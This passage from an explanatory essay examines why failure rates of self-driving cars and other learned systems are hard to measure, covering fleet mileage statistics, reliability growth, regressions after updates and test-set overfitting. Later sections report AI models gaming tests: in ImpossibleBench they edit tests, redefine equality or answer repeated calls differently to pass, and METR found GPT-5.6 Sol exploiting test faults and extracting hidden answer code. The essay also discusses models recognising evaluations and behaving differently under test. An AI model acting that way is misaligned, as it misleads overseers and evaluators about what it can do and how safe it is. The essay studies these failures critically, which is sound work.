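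Like Tesla's, these totals combine many versions of the software. If Waymo updated its cars every week, as Koopman guessed, and only miles since the last update counted, it would have fewer than 4 million miles for any one version. That is enough to detect a large increase in injuries, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths. Earlier miles still seem to count for something, since successive versions presumably share most of their behaviour, but how much depends on the reasons for trusting each update.

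### Tesla's larger and weaker record

Tesla's supervised fleet covers more miles in a year than Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion, but those miles were driven by the car and an attentive driver together. They are also harder to compare with ordinary driving. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, found that federal data on rural driving and Tesla's baseline differed by a factor of 5.7. He thought Tesla might have left out some dangerous rural roads, though he couldn't tell from what it had published. Whatever the cause, a discrepancy that large could outweigh any safety advantage Tesla claimed.

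Koopman also divided the 6.4 billion miles that Tesla claimed at the time by the 2.9 million American cars with FSD, which gives about 2,200 miles per car over its lifetime. Owners were therefore using FSD for only some of their driving, and were largely free to choose easier roads for it.

Tesla's older reports on Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, have similar problems. The company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use for the third quarter of 2025. Electrek points out that Tesla owners have newer cars than average and belong to groups that crash less. Tesla also stopped publishing the figures for over a year and edited the old ones when it resumed.

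Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles without an injury avoid the problem of a human supervisor preventing some of the crashes. By the formula, they support a rate below about 0.97 injury crashes per million miles. The rate is 3.77 for human drivers in Waymo's areas and 0.67 for Waymo. If Tesla's streets are comparable, its cars are probably safer than human drivers, but nobody can tell whether they are as safe as Waymo's. For deaths, 3.1 million miles is about 1 percent of the distance needed for a comparison with human drivers, even if no one is killed.

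Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. The insurance institute calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* noted that Tesla had published almost nothing about the safety of its 2025 taxi trial in Austin, in which employees still sat in the driver's seat. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, written by a self-described Tesla sceptic, tried to estimate crash rates from the reports that companies filed with the federal safety regulator between June and December 2025, but needed "a dizzying number of assumptions" for every company except Waymo.

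### Driving past a school bus

A low crash rate can also hide dangerous behavior. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. American states require traffic to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may run across the road. A taxi that passes the bus without hitting anyone adds to Waymo's mileage but not to its crashes, so each such violation slightly lowers the crash rate.

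Suppose a taxi illegally passes a school bus once in a million miles, and one in 1,000 of those passes hits a child. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would illegally pass about 271 buses, with a 76 percent chance of hitting no children, so an analyst with perfect crash records would probably see nothing wrong.

She would learn much more by counting each stopped school bus as a trial and each illegal pass as a failure. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, she would need 3,000 buses without a violation, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of miles needed for deaths. But she would first have to think of school buses or get the idea from a list of traffic laws. Illegally passing a school bus is a clear example of negligent driving, which Koopman included among the things that matter apart from the overall failure rate.

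The case especially helps those who argue for requirements, because legislators had already written this one down. Supporters of trials can answer that driving on real roads revealed the fault before the taxis had hit a child. Waymo responded by changing the software, so the count of school buses handled correctly had to start again.

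## Whether learning from failures leads to a known failure rate

Waymo's response to the school bus violations is part of a cycle that software testers have followed for decades. They run a program until it fails, fix the cause and run it again. Engineers use the term "reliability growth" for the fall in failure rate over many rounds, and it is the closest older counterpart of trial-and-error learning. When the cycle ends, the final version has hardly been run, although earlier versions failed many times.

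A reliability growth model is meant to use that history. Engineers record how often each version failed, fit a curve to the figures, and extend it to the version they have just repaired. If the curve is right, they don't have to restart the count after every fix.

### The wait for bug 23

Butler and Finelli tried this with data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected on six programs. As programmers removed six bugs from program A1, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077. Butler and Finelli treat the nth probability in this series as the rate at which the nth bug turns up.

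| Bug | Measured probability | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

The fitted line is straight when the probability p is on a logarithmic scale:

ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415n,

where n is the number of the bug. Each step along the line multiplies p by 0.24, so each repair removes about three quarters of the remaining failures.

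The target is again a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If the program handles 10 inputs a second, ten hours contain 360,000 inputs, and the target per input is one billionth divided by 360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The line gives 9.38 × 10⁻¹⁵ for bug 23, which is still too high, and 2.28 × 10⁻¹⁵ for bug 24. The programmers would therefore have to remove 23 bugs. Bug 23 would cause a failure on average once in 107 trillion inputs, so finding it at 10 inputs a second would take about 340,000 years.

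That wait has little to do with A1 in particular. The last bug to be removed must have a rate just above the target, so finding it takes nearly as long as testing for the target directly. Across the six programs, the last bug ranged from the 9th to the 58th, and the wait for it from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Those times are for one copy running in real time. A million copies could find A1's bug 23 in about four months, but somebody would have to judge whether each of the 107 trillion outputs was correct. Butler and Finelli point out that including this check often makes a test slower than real time.

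The line may also overestimate how much each repair helps. The last three repairs in the table reduced the failure probability by 19, 44 and 35 percent, well short of the line's three quarters. If later repairs averaged the same reduction as these three, the program would reach its target after about 70 bugs instead of 23. Six measurements are too few to determine which forecast is right, especially when the target is eleven orders of magnitude below the last measurement.

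### Why large faults surface first

Repairs usually bring smaller and smaller improvements. Littlewood and Strigini applied a growth model to failures from testing a command-and-control system to estimate the mean time to the next failure as testing went on.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Mean time to next failure | Test time per unit of mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
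| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

Suppose the designed braking function has two faults, one causing a failure in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the other in 1 of every million. The more frequent fault will almost certainly appear first, after about 1,000 encounters, and repairing it removes 99.9 percent of the failures. Testers then need about a million encounters, a thousand times as many, to find the other fault, and repairing it reduces the failure rate by only a thousandth as much as the first repair did.

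Real programs can have many small faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data Adams published in 1984 on some large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail from one of them about every five years, and each repair would lower that rate by only a thousandth.

Large fleets do help here. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they accumulate about 4,200 years of driving each year, so a fault of this size would appear somewhere in the fleet about every 14 months. No test laboratory could accumulate that much driving, but the public would bear the risk.

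Repairs can also introduce new faults. Suppose 1 repair in 50 adds a fault that causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. On average, each repair then adds 1 failure in 500,000 encounters. Repairing a fault that causes 1 failure in 1,000 encounters is still worthwhile, but repairing one that causes 1 in a million makes the program worse on average. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that, in some large systems, a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

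Most growth models assume that every fix works, or that the effects of bad fixes average out over time. Littlewood and Strigini consider this assumption unacceptable for a safety-critical system, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They think confidence in the last fix can come only from running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure arising from it. The program's earlier history may justify a more favourable prior, but it can't replace those failure-free trials.

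### Local repairs and retraining

Training also tends to correct common failures first. Among the learned braking function's ten million encounters, a situation that occurs once in 100 appears about 100,000 times, and one that occurs once in a million appears about ten times. For many kinds of neural network, average error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. If the error halves whenever the data quadruples, reducing it from 1 failure in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes 10,000 times as much data. The exponent varies from task to task, and the average error can fall even when performance in rare situations improves very slowly. Like the line for A1, the curve for average error is a forecast about a system that nobody has tested yet.

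Code fixes and retraining differ more in their side effects, since engineers can trace what a code change affects but retraining can alter any response. *Using Machine Learning to verify Machine Learning?*, a blog post from Foretellix, a company that sells verification tools, cites a talk in which Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, said that fixing a bug without changing anything else was one of the hard parts of verifying learned systems.

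Repairs to a driving system can leave its other behavior largely intact. The tool in *FixDrive* (2025) writes small additional driving rules for Apollo, an existing driving system, when Apollo handles a situation badly, for example by failing to yield during a right turn. Its developers tried the repairs in 269 other scenarios on three maps. The repaired system completed every scenario that Apollo had completed before, caused no new accidents and avoided one that had occurred before the repairs. This is encouraging, but 269 scenarios without new failures are still consistent with new failures in about 1 percent of similar scenarios.

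### Right answers that an update loses

The best measurements of what happens after a learned system changes come from language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave both versions the same questions from six benchmarks and counted negative flips, which are questions the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

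| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Formerly right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| MBPP (short programs) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, so a developer who looked only at the averages would have approved almost every update.

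Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, offer a correction that assumes a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If the old version's accuracy is a and the new version's is b, the share of all questions that go from right to wrong by luck is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1).

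Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly (41.5 percent). Its replacement, Qwen 3, had a higher overall accuracy of 43.6 percent but got 365 of those 1,245 questions wrong. With ten options per question, guessing would account for about 110 of the 365, leaving about 255 that luck doesn't explain.

Sheng and Lu ran each question only once per version. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate on average than Llama 3 but, by Cacioli's measure, did reliably worse on 10.3 percent of the questions. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but did reliably worse on 12.7 percent. For the Llama pair, a single-run comparison missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were within the noise.

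Cacioli's check against chance is hard to interpret. Randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many losses as the Qwen update did, and the Llama count used in the check, 270, doesn't match 10.3 percent of 2,000. The size of the changes is stronger evidence against chance. For at least half of the 560 Qwen questions that changed reliably in either direction, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or ten. Even if both versions had a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, luck would produce a change that large only about once in 25,000 tries.

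The losses also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, so someone who asks mostly about physics would have been better off with the old version. An update to driving software could likewise improve average performance while making the car drive worse on rainy nights.

Harmon and colleagues report more favourable results. They studied almost 30 combinations of a model and a further stage of training, which is closer to retraining a driving system than comparing two separately released models is. After they corrected for guessing, the losses were mostly low to moderate, and gains in mathematics and logic were often larger. Losses were generally smaller in larger models. Retraining therefore needn't cause widespread damage, but a loss that counts as low on an exam may be far too high for a car. They also warn against relying on averages,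 since remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

Retesting would take much less work if developers could predict which answers an update would break. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its output had shifted from the old model's, and found that none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of three examples, of 1.8 points, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

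These models all answered questions or wrote short programs, so their percentages can't be applied to cars. They do show that average performance can improve even as many new failures appear.

### Correcting many failures at once

Retraining can change behaviour anywhere, which can also be an advantage. Suppose the braking function misses 1,000 kinds of dimly lit object, each once in 100 million encounters. If each came from a separate fault in designed code, engineers would have to find and repair all 1,000. But the learned function may miss them all because it makes poor use of faint outlines. Training it on 50 kinds might then correct many of the other 950, including some that no car has encountered yet. A single adjustment of the parameters, called a gradient step, affects the response to many inputs.

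*From Failures to Fixes* (2025) describes a system that automates this kind of repair. A language model looks for a pattern in a driving model's failures, the system retrieves matching scenarios from a collection, and the driving model trains on them. The paper claims better safety and generalisation to rare conditions. However, the training step minimises unsafe behaviour in the selected scenarios, so developers still need to check that ordinary driving hasn't got worse.

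A single repair to designed software can also have broad effects. For example, correcting an error in the time-to-impact calculation would change the braking function's response to every obstacle. Still, where many rare failures share a learned cause, retraining could plausibly remove them faster than fixing bugs one by one. The makers could test this by keeping some of the 1,000 kinds out of training and measuring how many of those the retrained function handles. A good result would show that the system had improved on dim objects, but the makers would still need new representative trials to find its overall failure rate.

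### What to retest after an update

Tests of an update naturally start with the failure that prompted it. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a past failure into a set of related scenarios that engineers can rerun after an update, and records evidence of what caused the failure. If the car no longer hits the child behind the van, engineers can vary the scenario to see whether the cause is gone or is just less likely to produce a crash. These scenarios are less useful as a test if the makers also trained on them.

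A retrained network has no links from requirements to parameters to narrow the search for lost abilities, so its makers also need to repeat the tests that the old version passed and compare the results case by case. If the system's behaviour varies from run to run, they need to run each case several times. These old tests can reveal lost abilities but don't give the new failure rate, so the makers also need to test the network on new encounters drawn from the operational profile.

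The test software needs checking as well. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that its own test program for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, had been averaging empty entries into the scores. Correcting the error raised accuracy only from 48.3 to 48.5 percent, so a check of overall accuracy would have passed both the faulty and corrected programs.

### When earlier trials still count

The earlier example of car versions A and B relied on an assessor's confidence that the new version was no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what an assessor can conclude from such confidence about a safety system that acts on demand. The assessor in the paper is 99 percent confident that the old system fails in at most 1 of every 1,000 demands, and 90 percent confident that the new system is no worse.

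She could be wrong about the old system with probability 0.01 and about the comparison with probability 0.10. In the worst case these errors don't overlap, which leaves 0.89 for the possibility that both beliefs are right. Without further evidence, the remaining 0.11 could mean a system that fails every time. Her worst-case expected failure probability for the new system is therefore

1 − 0.89 × (1 − 0.001) = 0.111.

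A few clean demands on the new system improve this quickly.

| Clean demands on the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

An assessor who ignored the old system and treated all failure probabilities as equally likely would expect a failure probability of 0.083 after 10 clean demands and 0.0010 after 1,000. The old system's record helps a lot at first, but by 1,000 demands the estimate depends almost entirely on the new system's own record. The cautious assessor can't get below 0.001 however many clean demands she sees, because her stated beliefs never rule out a new system that fails at exactly that rate.

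Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor is too optimistic if she takes all her beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one, even when she is certain that the new one is no worse. An update might turn a terrible system into a mediocre one. The terrible system would soon have failed in testing, but the mediocre one may pass and go into service.

The 90 percent confidence also needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers in other fields gain such confidence by making small changes to a trusted design, replacing parts that have proved weak and keeping the interactions between parts simple. A retrained network offers little of this kind of evidence, and a better score on a benchmark of 3,000 questions can't make up for the lack if the required failure rate is one in a million.

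The old system's history is much stronger evidence if the assessor has some confidence that the system was perfect. If she also gives that possibility a 50 percent chance, her worst-case figure falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 clean demands and 0.000037 after 10,000. Few engineers could defend such a belief about a large neural network, but they might defend it about the simple brake monitor, which retraining leaves unchanged. The assessor would still need to be careful in using earlier trials of the monitor, because a retrained driver may cause emergencies that the monitor rarely faced before.

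## Whether a test that shaped the system can still measure it

After each update, the makers of the learned braking function would probably run the new version on the same 10,000 held-out cases and keep it only if it beat the old one. Even though those cases are never used in training, this selection favors versions that happen to suit them, so the score of the version that is kept will tend to be better than its performance on the road.

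### The best of 1,000 coin flippers

Suppose a company has 1,000 programs for deciding whether an image contains a person, and each one flips a coin. An engineer tests them all on the same 1,000 images. A program gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. The best of 1,000 such scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or about 551 right. The engineer picks that program and reports an accuracy of 55 percent, but on 1,000 new images it would get about 50 percent right.

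There was nothing wrong with the images. The engineer's mistake was to choose the program by its score and then report the same score as a measurement. The error bound for held-out cases doesn't help, because with 1,000 cases its margin is 4.3 points, and a range of 50.8 to 59.4 percent excludes the truth. That margin applies to one program chosen before the test. For the best of k programs, the engineer has to divide the 5 percent chance of error among all of them, which gives

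ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n)).

For the best of 1,000 programs tested on 1,000 images, the margin is 7.3 points, so a score of 55 percent is consistent with coin flipping. A larger test set shrinks the correction for choosing the best of many programs. With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.4 points for one program, 2.3 for the best of 1,000 and 3.0 for the best of a million.

### Building on earlier scores

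The correction works only if the engineer chooses the list of programs before seeing any results. Developers normally look at a score and then decide what to try next, which can make the test much less accurate than choosing the list in advance would.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using 20,000 artificial cases, half for training and half held out. Each case had 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin flip, so no program could truly predict the labels more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept a column of numbers only if it was correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves. A program that made predictions by adding up 500 of these columns scored over 63 percent on the held-out cases.

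By chance, each column the analyst kept pointed to the right label in about 50.6 percent of held-out cases. Adding 500 columns together raised the advantage over guessing to 13 points. The margin of error would have been only 2.5 points even for 10,000 programs fixed in advance, but that margin did not apply to the final program, because the analyst built it from the earlier answers.

According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019), a developer who sees k scores on n questions with two possible answers can, in the worst case, build a program whose score is too high by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Seeing four times as many scores therefore doubles the possible error. Inflating the score this way is harder when the questions have more possible answers. If the list of programs is fixed in advance, going from 1,000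 programs to 4,000 raises the margin of error on 10,000 cases only from 2.3 to 2.4 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. Developers never see the held-out cases and must send each question to a program that has access to them. If the score on the training data is close to the held-out score, the program returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After doing this a set number of times, it stops answering. In the coin-flip experiment, this kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

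The mathematical guarantee requires a lot of data, though. To give a developer 1,000 scores, each accurate to within 10 points, with 95 percent confidence, the theorem needs about 1.7 million held-out cases, even if the guarantee may lapse the first time the developer overfits. The experiment used looser settings than the proof needs, and the researchers say they didn't intend the proof's values for direct use.

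### New photographs for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. If reusing a test set does as much harm in practice as it can in theory, the classifiers' scores should have been badly inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets. They took new images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them.

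| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a method older than modern networks | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new images, but their order hardly changed. The best ImageNet model came third and the fourth-best came first, while AlexNet kept its place near the bottom.

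Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. Overfitting to the old test sets doesn't explain them well either. It should have hurt later models the most, since they came after more years of tuning, but each extra point on the original images corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

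Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They asked at least ten online workers whether each ImageNet candidate showed the object in question, and used the answers to build three test sets of correctly labelled pictures, all from the same website. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the set that most closely matched ImageNet's own rate of agreement. It was 3.2 points below on images that at least 70 percent of workers confirmed, and 2.1 points above on the images with the most agreement.

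The study couldn't rule out that tuning had hurt every model about equally, which would leave their order unchanged. But it is good evidence that people can reuse a test set for years and still tell better models from worse ones. One possible reason is that researchers build only on clear improvements and so extract little information from each score. Another is that the models people train are too similar for one to outscore another by luck.

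A safety argument needs the failure rate itself, which held up much less well. The best CIFAR-10 model got 1.6 percent of the original images wrong (95 percent interval 1.4 to 1.9) and 4.5 percent of the new ones, nearly three times the rate. An engineer could have relied on the original test to choose this model over its rivals, but not to promise an error rate below 2 percent after even a small change in how people picked the photographs.

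Results from competitions are similar. On the platform Kaggle, a public ranking shows contestants' scores on one set of cases throughout a contest, and the organisers use another set once to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But in a physics contest with almost 2,000 participants, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. It had adjusted its program's parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

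Automated tuning doesn't always cause this kind of overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for good training settings and found none in about 60 percent of them and at least some in the rest. A reused test still seems to measure a system fairly well when people consult it occasionally, but less reliably when a program searches for whatever raises the score.

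### Passing tests without solving the task

Training on test results is the most thorough search of this sort. Programmers check code with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Developers also use these tests to train language models to program. The model writes a program, the tests run on it, and the model receives a reward if the program passes.

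Suppose the task is to write a program that determines whether a number is prime, and the tests use 7, 9 and 11. A program that contains only the answers for those three numbers earns the same reward as a correct one. On a harder task, the model might write a correct program in 1 attempt out of 1,000 and a program that merely recognises the test inputs in 1 out of 100. Ten of every eleven rewards would then go to the shortcut, and training would make it more common. The pass rate would rise, and anyone watching only that number would think the model was getting better at programming.

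The traffic-light exploit in Tartu was the same kind of failure. Such failures can be hard to count in code, because a researcher who sees a passed test usually has to read the program to find out whether it passed legitimately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by giving models tasks that no program could pass legitimately.

The researchers started with LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real faults from public software projects. Each task comes with a written description and tests, and they changed the tests to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, they altered one expected answer, so that a test might require f(2) to equal 5 when the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added the wrong one, so that f(2) had to equal both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench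 tasks, they also checked that the original human repair failed the altered tests.

Under the instructions, models had to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicted the description. A pass therefore meant the model had broken its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

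Some programs edited the tests. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison was true, or counted how often the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time. Some of the one-off passes could be excused, since a model might treat the altered test as a correction to the description. This doesn't excuse passing the conflicting tasks, because no sensible program gives two different answers to the same question.

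Small changes in the setup greatly affected how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under the loosest wording of the instructions and on 1 percent under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help lowered its cheating rate from 54 percent to 9 percent, but the same option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

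The experiment shows that a pass can be weak evidence that a program meets its description, even when the instructions forbid the shortcut. These rates don't mean that 76 percent of GPT-5's passes on ordinary SWE-bench tasks were fraudulent, since a model can pass those tasks legitimately and often does. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of training with tests as rewards.

### Eleven hours or 270

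The same problem has made one of the best-known measures of AI progress hard to interpret. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. METR (2026) reported that the model exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

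| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants the task done as described. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

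METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. To judge whether the model was far ahead of its competitors, it relied instead on other scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. The two lower estimates also depend on METR having caught the cheating. The language models that Zhong and colleagues used to look for cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the simpler tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks.

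### Faulty tests and remembered answers

A test score can also mislead when the model has broken no rule. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems checked by experienced programmers, to compare coding models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

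The auditors took 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

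The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that a model had trouble with, so it can't be extended to the whole set. But 82 faulty problems are still 16.4 percent of the 500. A programmer who worked only from the descriptions, failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6 percent, barely above the record at the time.

Models could score higher if their training data included the answers. The problems come from public software projects, whose code and release notes are common training material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, and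 in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the project's release notes.

The two defects push the score in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. A model that has seen the repair knows the name that a faulty test requires, while a model that programs better but hasn't seen the repair can only guess. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory more than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, now labels it flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

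### Systems that can tell they are being tested

When engineers use a failure rate measured in testing to predict failures in use, they assume that the system behaves the same way in both. Designed software has violated this assumption. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only during those tests. Investigators could look for these instructions in the code because somebody had written them. A learned system could come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it and without any line of code specifying it.

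Language models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. A year later, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and reported "substantial situational awareness".

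A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave any better because of it. But if a model did both, its measured failure rate could be far too low. Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 500 uses, recognises 90 percent of tests, and never fails in the ones it recognises. Testers would see a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. They would have a 55 percent chance of running 3,000 trials without a failure, which is enough to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. If the model recognised no tests, that chance would be about a quarter of 1 percent. More trials of the same kind would only give the testers a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

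METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see and OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less under test, METR might worry more, because those models could have become better at avoiding detection.

### Keeping training and testing apart

The usual precaution is to divide the data into three parts, one for training, one for tuning and choosing between versions, and one that stays sealed until the end. Machine-learning developers often call the middle part the "validation set", but the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) recommends against the term because regulators use "validation" for evidence that a finished device serves its intended use. The sealed part gives an unbiased measurement the first time, but people rarely use it only once. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by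 Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged the risk of overfitting even though no contestant had seen the tasks.

Medical regulators have gone further than most in writing rules for this. In its guidance for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the US regulator, the FDA, warns that a program can become tuned to test images its makers use repeatedly, and encourages them to collect new ones. The FDA says makers who still want to reuse images should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often they use each one, log every access, and show developers only summary results.

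The FDA also asks for separate scores on the reused and the new images. If a program finds 95 percent of tumours in the reused images but 88 percent in new ones of similar difficulty, its makers have probably tuned it to the old ones. The check is sensible, but small groups of images give uncertain scores, and the guidance isn't legally binding.

In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators published ten broader principles, which appear in Britain as MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). IMDRF published an international version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Its fourth principle requires training and test data to be independent, and asks makers to consider whether shared patients, hospitals or collection methods could link them. A program trained on one scan of a patient has an unfair advantage when tested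 on another scan of that patient, even though the files are different. A later draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), tells makers to plan, before development begins, for enough data to keep the training and test sets separate.

Driving data has the same kind of hidden links between training and test sets. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman imagines a company that trains a car to avoid people using helpers in orange safety shirts. The car might learn to avoid orange shirts rather than people. Testing it on held-out recordings from the same afternoon would not reveal the problem, because everyone in them also wears an orange shirt. Koopman compares training and testing on such similar data to memorising flash cards for an exam.

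Showing that test data is independent of training data is hardest when the device maker didn't train the model. IMDRF notes that makers may build products on large general models whose origins they don't control. A hospital supplier can keep its test scans away from its own engineers, but may be unable to find out whether a language model's developer had already collected them from the internet.

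Freshly written or recorded cases avoid that problem, but many are needed. If every release of the braking function had to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 on cases that had influenced no earlier decision, each release would need 30,000 new encounters, or about 1.6 million a year for weekly releases. New cases can also differ from the old ones in difficulty, as the new ImageNet photographs did, so a different score doesn't by itself mean that the system has changed.

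Outside testers have less reason to tune a system to its test, and Koopman has long wanted car makers to justify their safety claims to an independent agency. But testers' independence depends on their contract. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally stop it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

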